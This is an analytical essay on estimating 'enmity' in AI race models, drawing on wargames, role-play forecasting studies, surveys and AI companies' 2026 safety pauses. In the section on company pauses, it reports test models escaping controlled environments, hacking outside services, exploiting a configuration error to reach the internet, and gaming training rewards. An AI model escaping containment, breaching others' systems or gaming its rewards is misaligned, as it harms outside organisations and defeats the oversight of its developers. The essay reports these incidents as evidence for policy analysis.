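If officials and ordinary people respond to the same situation in the same way, researchers can run large online experiments with ordinary people instead of taking up officials' time. Joshua Kertzer tested this in a 2022 article by collecting experiments run on both political elites and the public. For each of 162 comparisons, he asked whether the treatment changed the two groups' answers by different amounts. The difference was statistically significant in only 19 comparisons (11.7%) after a correction for the number of tests, according to Guntermann and Lenz in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*.

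Kertzer also found that elites and the public hold similar attitudes on foreign policy once he controlled for demographics. He concludes that many gaps in attitudes come from who the elites are rather than from their expertise (abstract, quoted in part in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?*, 2020). Guntermann and Lenz confirmed the result on attitudes in a separate analysis.

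The experimental result is harder to interpret. A treatment that affects nobody will produce no gap between elites and the public, so a comparison is informative only if the treatment worked. Samples also tend to be small because officials are hard to recruit. If an experiment had 200 officials and 1,000 citizens, with half of each group in each condition, and about half of all participants chose a given option, the gap in effects would have to be about 22 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many of the 143 comparisons without a significant gap may therefore have missed a moderate one.

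SIGNAL's results agree with Kertzer's, with the same caution about precision. Games with more players who had worked in national security, or who reported knowledge of nuclear issues, had about as much nuclear use as other games. Individual players who reported such knowledge were somewhat less likely to use a nuclear weapon first, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). In the survey, older respondents recommended nuclear use less often and conservatives more often, but neither pattern appeared in the game's overall rate of nuclear use. A personal trait that affects answers to a questionnaire may have less effect on choices in a game, where players also react to each other.

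For a race model, this mildly supports using ordinary participants to study how a change, such as adding a third competitor, affects behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the level of a leader's enmity. The 162 comparisons were about political elites, and the people who run AI companies are a small group, not a random sample. Similar averages also provide little reassurance if the most reckless actor determines the danger, as in Polborn's model.

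### Playing someone unlike yourself

Players of AI strategy games also have to imagine preferences they don't share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players were not adept at switching quickly between presidents of different parties. None of the 43 sessions took place in China, and Americans probably have more trouble playing its leaders, whose internal arguments they can't follow in the newspapers.

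The facilitators found that China's teams were generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk, while elections disrupted American strategy. This may be a real advantage of a government that doesn't face elections. But players who know a country less well may also play it as calm and unified because they don't know about its factions and scandals. Anyone who used these sessions to set a model's parameters for China would be treating the players' impression of the country as fact.

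An organiser could measure how much the player's background matters by having American and Chinese participants each play both countries, with roles assigned at random. Here are invented estimates of enmity from such an experiment:

| Players | Enmity when playing the United States | Enmity when playing China |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each group plays the other country as more hostile than that country's own citizens do. With *q* at 0.5, China as played by the Americans would deploy at risks of up to 40%, but as played by the Chinese participants it would deploy only at risks of up to 20%. Neither figure is necessarily right, since people may flatter their own government. A model should therefore use a range from 0.4 to 0.8 as its input, and sessions with only Western players would not show how wide that range is.

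If instead all four numbers were 0.5, the players would probably be bringing their own preferences to every role. The experiment would still be useful for measuring the participants, but it would provide no information about either government.

### Testing role-play against real decisions

The most direct test is to have people act out a real conflict and see whether they reach the same decision as the real parties. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, did this with disputes whose outcomes he knew. They included a protest by artists who had occupied a gallery to demand government support, a nurses' pay dispute, and a threatened strike by professional athletes for a share of revenue.

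In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts for six conflicts. University students also made forecasts, some using only their own judgement and some by acting out the parties' roles. According to *Role Play Works*, everyone chose the most likely decision from a list, and five of the six conflicts involved interaction between the parties. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the comparison to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. The shares of correct forecasts were:

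| Method | Five conflicts with interaction (2002) | Eight conflicts (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 27% | 32% |
| Students acting out the roles | 61% | 62% |

The role-players were right about twice as often as the experts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method in which forecasters listed similar past conflicts and based their forecasts on the outcomes. These forecasts were right 45% of the time. The thesis also reports that expertise did not seem to improve accuracy, although experts had expected it to, which is encouraging for studies that can't recruit ministers.

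After other researchers published comments on the 2002 study, Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion that role-playing should come ahead of game theory and unaided judgement. One commentator, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the race model), argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) that the study's design had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-playing was probably larger. Armstrong had worked on role-playing himself, so he was not a neutral judge.

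Armstrong's review of the wider evidence, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*, also favours role-playing. Across five actual situations, 56% of 143 role-playing predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. The review recommends that players read about their roles before they read about the situation, and it finds role-playing most useful when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. An AI race between two governments after a technical breakthrough fits that description fairly well, but a game with four or more teams and several years of events fits it less well.

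#### How strong the evidence is

The 2004 study's 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts. Some conflicts are easier to act out correctly than others, so forecasts of the same conflict tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation within each conflict were 0.3, the 105 forecasts would count as about 23 independent ones, and a 95% interval around their 62% accuracy would run from roughly 42% to 82%. Role-playing would still probably beat the other methods, but 62% isn't a reliable estimate of its accuracy in a new field.

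The game theorists' poor results may also be weaker evidence about game theory than they seem. A game theorist who reads a short description of a nurses' strike has to guess how much each side values a settlement and how long it can hold out, and race modellers have the same problem. Good theory with guessed payoffs did no better than students' intuition, which is a reason to measure the payoffs and to be wary of models with unmeasured ones.

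Acting out the interaction seems important. Green and Armstrong later asked people to think carefully about how each party would see a conflict, without acting it out, and only about a third of their forecasts were right, hardly better than guessing. Asking experts in a questionnaire what China's leaders would do is therefore a poor substitute for a game. The crisis wargame might also lose some of this benefit because its teams have no opponent, which is a drawback of the design that makes it so efficient.

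#### A correct decision is not a correct parameter

Green's studies tested whether role-players reach the same decision as the real parties. A race model requires a numerical value for enmity, but a single decision only bounds it on one side. If *r* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, a group that plays a chief executive with an enmity of 0.65 will correctly forecast that a real chief executive with an enmity of 0.95 deploys.

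A role-player can agree with a leader on most decisions and still have a different enmity. Suppose that both follow the deployment rule without mistakes, and that the ratio of *r* to *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They disagree only when the ratio falls between their two enmities, so if the player's enmity is 0.2 too high, they still agree in 80% of decisions. But in the simplest two-team race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with µ = 1, raising enmity by that much, from 0.5 to 0.7, increases the risk of disaster from zero to about 29%.

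Agreement would have to hold across many decisions with different risks before we could infer much about enmity from it. Nobody has such a record for AI. No race to advanced AI has finished, so there is no outcome to compare with a session of Intelligence Rising. A high success rate in predicting the outcomes of strikes and gallery occupations doesn't make up for this, because the nurses and artists involved could not destroy the other side and themselves by acting too soon.

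Researchers could come closer by using past decisions in which a company or government had to launch a risky technology early or keep testing while a rival caught up. They would choose cases where the people involved had written down their estimates of the danger and of the rival's progress, and disguise each case so that players could not recognise it. If role-players made the same choices as the real leaders over a wide range of *r* and *q*, the two groups would have to have similar enmities.

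## Surveys and the real decisions of AI companies

Green compared role-players with people who had really faced the decision. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times gave up some speed for safety and published their reasons, which is roughly the kind of decision that race models describe. Pollsters have also asked the public and AI researchers about the danger. These decisions and surveys add to the evidence from strategy games, but neither gives a value for enmity, *e*.

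### Polls about speed and danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites two polls of Americans that an AI agent found. In February 2026, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In October 2025, 53% told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to "destroy humanity" someday.

"Too quickly" is a judgement about everybody's pace, while enmity affects what one actor does when the others won't slow down. Someone can think the whole industry is reckless and still want their own country to win the race. The 53% figure is about how likely a disaster is, and people who agree on that may differ greatly in how much risk they would accept to beat a rival.

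Surveys of experts have the same gap. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. These figures are too broad even as estimates of *r*, the risk of disaster, because the deployment rule (deploy if *r* < *q* × *e*) uses only the extra risk from deploying now instead of waiting. If a year's delay would lower the total risk from 10% to 8%, *r* would be two percentage points.

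Executives' estimates don't reveal their enmity either. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". The author models two rivals who can each build superintelligent AI or refrain. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't, which happens with probability *p*. If the other side refrains, building is worthwhile only when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). A chief executive who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a joint pause at any risk above 10%. Amodei and Musk have kept building, which might mean that they weigh the outcomes differently or that they don't expect their rivals to stop.

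A better survey question would state *q*, the chance of losing by waiting, and ask for *r*. For example, it could ask, "If your country's leading AI company waits a year to make its system safe, there is an even chance that a Chinese company gets there first with a safe system. What is the highest chance of catastrophe at which your company should go ahead now?" An answer of 5% implies an enmity of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The question would be easy to ask, but the answers would be as hypothetical as the unpaid lottery choices, which failed to show how cautious people become when the stakes are real.

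### The value of an American life

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the value that American government agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, around $10 million, instead of asking people about AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

He then works out how much people should spend each year on making AI safer, given that they could consume the money instead. If *s* is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

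*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where δ is the risk of extinction, η (eta) is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, and 180 for *V*, the formula gives a little under 2% of income.

The best level of spending is much higher in Jones's full model, mainly because spending is more effective there. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also drew the uncertain parameters at random ten million times. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

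These are the preferences of a typical, selfish American of about 40, as inferred from the figure the agencies use. Economists mostly derive such figures from small risks, such as those that workers accept for higher pay, so applying them to extinction means extrapolating in a way similar to what Rabin criticised. Jones also assumes that somebody will build AI and leaves out rivals, so his model contains neither *q* nor *e*. In earlier work he found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI would also make them live longer.

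The method could still be extended to estimate the public's enmity by asking people how much they would pay to prevent a safe Chinese victory, though nobody appears to have done so. If people would pay $1 million each, out of a remaining life worth $10 million, their enmity would be about 0.1. They would then accept a 5% risk of disaster if waiting meant a 50% chance of losing.

An AI company's enmity may be much higher, because it bears only a small part of the cost of a disaster. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.04% chance of killing every American has an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that paid for the risks it imposed on others could not afford even that chance. Jones notes that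 AI companies' actions hugely affect outsiders, which is a reason not to use his numbers for the companies.

### Companies that gave up speed in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

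OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which is one of the few published figures for the resources an AI company uses on safety. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. By then, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

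Less than three weeks later, OpenAI stopped again. It paused the training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments, and some of the agents escaped and reached the live internet. The risk was therefore larger than the company knew when it decided to restart in August.

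OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's slowdowns began earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In the summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

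#### The weaker pledge

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, though people often took this commitment as unconditional.

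A promise to stop at a fixed level of danger does not depend on what rivals do, and any actor with some enmity would want an exception for when its rivals keep going. The policy change suggests that Anthropic has some enmity or distrusts its rivals' safety, but it does not show how strong either is.

After February, Anthropic froze, paused and delayed more of its work than it is known to have done before, although its models had also become more dangerous. A modeller who relied on the written policy would have expected the company to become less cautious, so written policies seem a poor guide to a company's conduct.

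### One delay as a data point

Anthropic's most recent delay is the most useful to a modeller, because no incident forced it and the company described the state of the race. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic mainly wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

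Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay and the approximate lead are known, but he gave no figure for how much risk the delay would remove or how likely it was to make Anthropic lose the race, so *r*, *q* and *e* are unknown.

A decision to wait is still valuable, because it can give an upper bound on enmity, which the game records could not. Safety work helps a company only if it goes on to win, whereas a delay costs it *e* whenever it turns a win into a loss. If the delay removes a risk completely, waiting is better when

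chance of winning × risk removed > added chance of losing × *e*

Suppose that Anthropic's closest rival is equally likely to finish at any time from three months before it to three months after it. Anthropic then wins half the time, and a six-week delay raises its chance of losing by 6/26, or 23 percentage points. If the range is six months either way, the increase is 12 points. The table gives the highest enmity at which waiting would make sense:

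| Risk removed by six weeks of work | Rival within three months | Rival within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.87 |

If Anthropic waited to remove a 1% risk, that would suggest it hardly cared which company won, whereas waiting six weeks to remove what it thought was a 20% risk would reveal little about its enmity. An analyst would have to know how much risk Anthropic thought the wait would remove, and Amodei's public statements don't settle that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. A race model based on his view would need to include how fast the danger falls with time and effort, as well as its initial size.

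Others who follow the industry closely disagree with him about that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, six weeks of slowdown would remove almost none of the risk.

#### Why the bound may not hold

Better protection against theft also protects Anthropic's lead. If a rival could steal the next model, securing it first might improve Anthropic's chance of winning, in which case even a company with an enmity of 1 would wait. Only the part of the delay spent on alignment is evidence of how Anthropic trades safety against speed, and it is not reported separately from the time spent on security.

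The added chance of losing may also be smaller than the table assumes, because a company that starts pretraining six weeks late might make up some of the time later. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, some of which might have interrupted work anyway.

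Enmity also varies by rival. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which suggests that he would mind a Chinese victory much more than an OpenAI one. Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, so a six-week delay adds little to the chance of losing to them. The decision is therefore mostly evidence about Anthropic's attitude to its American competitors, and a modeller shouldn't use it to estimate enmity in a race between the United States and China.

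#### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

The danger is much the same in both cases, but a company falls behind its rivals only when it waits alone. If Anthropic had no enmity, or believed that waiting could not make it lose the race, it would have no reason to choose a shorter delay for itself. The gap between the two figures suggests that *q* × *e* is above zero. It doesn't show how large *q* × *e* is, because waiting 14 days is a bigger commitment than recommending that Congress require 90, and a mandatory delay might suit Anthropic for other reasons.

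An earlier decision concerned a finished model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The company knew that waiting would use up its lead, and it waited four months. This is closer to the decision in the deployment rule than the pretraining delay is, but again there is no published estimate of the risk.

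### How far to trust the record

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders also can't check when pretraining starts. The blog's author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to Anthropic's business. A month later, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei presented it as evidence of responsibility.

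In a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety evaluators, found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The companies may have had reasons to slow down besides the danger itself. Both had just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company in that position has to think about lawsuits, regulators, customers and its own staff. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra. One person quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last. If a company pauses partly to avoid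 a lawsuit, an analyst who attributes the whole pause to the risk of catastrophe will underestimate the company's enmity.

Investors don't seem to have reacted badly to Anthropic's delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%. But a major index was adding the shares that same day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would do the company no harm.

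There are also very few decisions, made by even fewer people. Two companies account for every pause described here, and they influence each other. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the investigation in which Anthropic discovered its own incidents. Because the companies react to the same events, their half a dozen pauses count as perhaps two or three independent observations.

Announced pauses are also a biased sample, because companies rarely publish a decision to carry on as planned. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. Each release was a decision to go ahead and could provide a lower bound on enmity, while each delay could provide an upper bound. An analyst would need the risk estimates behind both kinds of decision, so the companies would have to share internal documents that they have good reason to keep private.

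### Why companies waited and game teams did not

In Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns. Real companies, with far more to lose commercially, delayed repeatedly in a single year. The players may have been more reckless than the people they represented, but we can't conclude that from this comparison because the two decisions differ so much.

The game ends when a team deploys radically transformative AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding when to resume some training or release one model in a series. If a rival overtakes Anthropic this winter, Anthropic can try again with its next model, so a six-week delay is a much smaller loss than losing the whole race. The harm at stake was also smaller in most cases. OpenAI's pauses were mainly about hacking and escapes from test environments, which can be serious without being existential.

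The two pauses in OpenAI's training lasted 14 and 11 days, while a team that waits in the game gives its rivals a full two-year round. The same company might therefore accept a pause of days but refuse one of two years.

Companies also learn from what happens to them. OpenAI's models had already escaped when it paused, so its managers had seen the problem, whereas the players had only a facilitator's description and a dice roll still to come. Many players knew about AI risk, but none had needed to explain to another company why an AI system was in its servers, as OpenAI did in July.

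The company pauses are more like the pauses that teams made earlier in the game. An organiser could test the players by giving them a disguised version of Anthropic's choice of November 2026, with a lead of a few months and a training run ready to start, and asking how many weeks they would wait. If most teams would not wait at all, the game probably exaggerates recklessness in this situation.

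## Using the estimates in a race model

None of the evidence so far gives a value of enmity, *e*, for the people who run governments or AI companies, but a modeller still has to put numbers into the equations. An estimate from a strategy game could serve as the parameter's value, as evidence for updating the modeller's existing beliefs about it, or as a guide to the range of values to try. Each use requires less trust in the game than the one before it.

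### As a single value

The simplest procedure is to set *e* to the game's estimate and run the model once. This makes sense when the model describes the players themselves. For example, a modeller could reasonably use the parameters of the last hundred participants in a paid race to predict how the next hundred will behave. To describe leaders, a modeller must also assume that the players chose as leaders would, and that the wording, the stakes and the length of a round did not affect their choices.

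Race models can also magnify small errors in *e*. In the simplest two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1 is compatible with risks of disaster from zero to 29%. Even a correct average enmity can give the wrong average risk. An enmity of 0.6 gives a 17% risk, but if half of all pairs of rivals had an enmity of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, the average risk would be 22%.

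### As discounted evidence

A modeller can instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter, and update it with the game data. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives every observation full weight, which is too much for sessions whose players were not the people of interest.

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, describe a way to count such data in part. Their main examples are medical studies where the analyst also has data from an earlier, similar study. The likelihood of the earlier data is the probability of observing them, given each possible value of the parameter. Ibrahim and Chen raise it to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

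power prior ∝ (likelihood of the earlier data)^*a* × initial prior

The earlier data count in full at a weight of *a* = 1 and not at all at *a* = 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the weight multiplies the counts, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows. With a weight of 0.25, the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, none of which had a delayed deployment, count as about 11 sessions (0.25 × 43).

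Suppose that somebody now runs 20 better-designed sessions and sees a delay in five of them. If every proportion was equally plausible at the start, the combined estimates are:

| Weight on the old sessions | The 43 count as | Estimated share of sessions with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 9% |
| 0.25 | about 11 | 18% |
| 0.1 | about 4 | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 27% |

This discount is in addition to the one for sessions that are similar because they share a facilitator. If that similarity already reduces the 43 sessions to the equivalent of about 12 independent ones, a weight of 0.25 reduces them to about three.

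#### Choosing the weight

The choice of weight is a judgement. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several settings, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give them a lot, rather than relying on one. Analysts can also treat the weight as uncertain and give it its own prior, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes.

In medicine, the analyst can see whether the new patients respond like the old ones, which helps somewhat in choosing the weight. A modeller has no comparable set of decisions by heads of government, so the weight given to the game data depends on an opinion about how closely a think-tank team playing the White House resembles the real one.

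The choice can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen used a trial of the drug AZT with 823 people to help interpret a later trial with 183. When the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02 or 0.26, the 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero. At 0.53 it narrowly excluded zero, so a reader would conclude that the drug worked. The intervals changed little when the settings changed moderately, which Ibrahim and Chen found reassuring.

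#### A discount does not remove a bias

A low weight makes the data count for less but doesn't correct a bias, even when its direction is known. When Ibrahim and Chen lowered the weight in a simulated example, the prior became flatter but its peak hardly moved. A modeller who thinks that a game exaggerates enmity should therefore also shift the estimate.

In an invented example, the modeller's prior for a leader's enmity is centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the estimate from a game is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1.

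| Treatment of the game's estimate | Combined estimate of *e* |
|---|---|
| Count it in full | 0.72 |
| Give it a weight of 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Subtract a bias of 0.2, give or take 0.2 | 0.49 |

The last row requires an opinion about the size and direction of the bias. The direction is not obvious because victory conditions and an audience of colleagues may push players in opposite directions.

### As a range to explore

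The third use avoids choosing a weight. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND report by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), proposes robust decision-making for situations of deep uncertainty, in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

The analyst picks a wide range for each uncertain parameter and runs the model for hundreds to millions of combinations of values. In each combination, a policy's regret is how much worse its result is than that of the best available policy. A robust policy has a small regret across a wide range of combinations. The analyst then searches for combinations where the policy does badly, and either improves the policy or works out how likely those combinations must be to justify choosing a different one.

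Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this with policies for sustainable development over the 21st century. Their preferred policy set near-term emissions targets but did not enforce them if they proved too costly. Its regret was above 2% in only 51 of 2,278 scenarios. In those 51, a policy that enforced its targets whatever the cost did best on average. The stricter policy was the better choice only if each of the 51 scenarios was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, giving the 51 a combined probability of almost 19%. A decision-maker therefore only needs to know whether their combined probability is above or below 19%.

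The method has since been used outside environmental policy. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied it to the mix of munitions a military should buy and found a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures.

For a race model, the parameters to vary would include *e*, *r* (the risk of disaster) and *q* (the chance of losing by waiting). Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of including implausible futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm. Widening a range therefore takes weaker evidence than narrowing it. If a modeller had planned to try enmities from 0 to 0.5, and expert players kept deploying when only a higher enmity would justify it, their choices would be a good reason to extend the range but a much weaker reason to drop the low values.

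### Choosing between two policies

Suppose that an actor faces a 30% risk of disaster if it deploys now and an 80% chance of losing if it waits. It deploys if *r* < *q* × *e*, which here means if *e* is above 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A government can afford one of two policies:

- Policy A halves *q* to 0.4, perhaps through an agreement that makes rivals wait too. The actor then deploys only if *e* is above 0.75.
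- Policy B halves *r* to 0.15, perhaps by paying for safety research. The actor then deploys if *e* is above about 0.19, but at half the risk.

If waiting removes the danger, as the deployment rule assumes, the risk of disaster is:

| Enmity *e* | No policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.19 to 0.375 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.375 to 0.75 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Above 0.75 | 30% | 30% | 15% |

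Policy A gives the lower risk when enmity is between 0.19 and 0.75, and policy B gives the lower risk above 0.75. Between 0.19 and 0.375, policy B is worse than doing nothing, because it makes deploying safe enough that an actor that would otherwise have waited chooses to deploy.

The largest regret is 15 percentage points for both policies, so the statistician L. J. Savage's rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret doesn't favor either one. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each row is. On average, policy A is better whenever *e* is more likely to lie between 0.19 and 0.75 than above 0.75.

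#### What the games would have to show

In this example, the government needs to know only whether *e* is above or below 0.75, so a single choice from each team is enough. A facilitator could tell each team that *r* is 30% and *q* is 40%, and ask for a written decision. A team that follows the rule and waits has an enmity below 0.75.

If 15 of 20 independent teams waited, that would be fairly good evidence that most such teams are below the threshold. If such teams were evenly split, 15 or more of the 20 would wait only 2% of the time. But if several actors could each cause a disaster, it is not enough for most of them to be below the threshold. If a quarter of actors are above 0.75, there is a 58% chance that at least one of any three is above it.

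The threshold also shows when the choice of discount matters. In the invented case above, where the game's estimate was 0.8, the chance that *e* is above 0.75 is 37% if the modeller counts the game in full, 14% with a weight of 0.25, and 4% after the correction for bias. Policy A is the better choice in all three cases, so a modeller and a critic who disagree about the weight can still choose the same policy. If the game had given 0.9 instead, the choice would depend on the weight, with policy A better below about 0.58 and policy B better above that.

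#### Varying the other parameters

Policy B becomes better once *e* exceeds 2*r*/*q*, so the figure of 0.75 depends on the assumed *r* and *q*. With *q* still at 0.8, a risk of 10% lowers the threshold to 0.25. A risk of 40% or more raises it to at least 1, so policy A would be at least as good as policy B for any enmity up to 1.

A robustness analysis would therefore vary all three parameters. If *r*, *q* and *e* are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, policy A gives the lower risk in 33% of combinations and policy B in 12.5%, and they tie in the rest. If *r* is at most 10%, policy A is better in only 20% of combinations and policy B in 69%. When the danger is small, actors usually deploy under either policy, so making deployment safer helps more than reducing the pressure to hurry. A modeller who must choose between studying enmity and the risk of disaster might do better to start with the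 risk.

Randomness in the actors' choices matters less. If actors follow the logit rule with λ = 10, the threshold in the original example falls only from 0.75 to about 0.74.

#### Surprises from the games

Varying the parameters can't reveal what the model leaves out, so Lempert and colleagues asked a group of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat their preferred policy. The experts proposed a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic and a change in the values of future generations. To include these, Lempert and colleagues had to change the model's structure as well as its numbers.

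Strategy games could supply such surprises for race models. In Intelligence Rising, for example, at least one party usually defected from an agreement. Suppose that policy A is a treaty, and that *q* returns to 0.8 if the treaty collapses. An actor with an enmity of 0.5 would deploy only if it put the chance of collapse above 50%, whereas an actor with an enmity of 0.7 would deploy if it put that chance above 7%. Policy A is therefore fragile for the second actor, although the table of risks makes it look equally good for both.

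### The dispute over taking numbers from games

Many wargame designers think measurement misses the point of a game. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that a game's power comes from transforming its players. They think a game engages players in a way closer to real life than a novel or a film does, and gives them a "synthetic experience" that prepares them for uncertain situations. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. By this standard, a session of Intelligence Rising succeeds if an official who played it later handles a real crisis better, even if nobody recorded *r* and *q*.

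Perla and McGrady distinguish the story that the designers write from the story that the players construct through their own decisions. Fixing the probabilities and limiting the players to one decision makes a better experiment, but it removes most of the players' story. Their argument suggests that collecting information from players' choices involves this tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the choices contain no information.

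The wargame designers Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense mistake wargames for computer simulations that produce quantitative analysis, when wargaming is about human decision-making. This is a good objection to using a game to predict how a missile will perform, but a weaker one to estimating enmity, because enmity is a quantity that describes human decisions.

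The Hoover Institution similarly sees wargames as valuable for understanding choices, not for generating better data about outcomes. But it also wants researchers to look for patterns across many games, and is building an open archive of wargaming data for this purpose. An archive that included players' beliefs about *r* and *q* would make enmity much easier to estimate.

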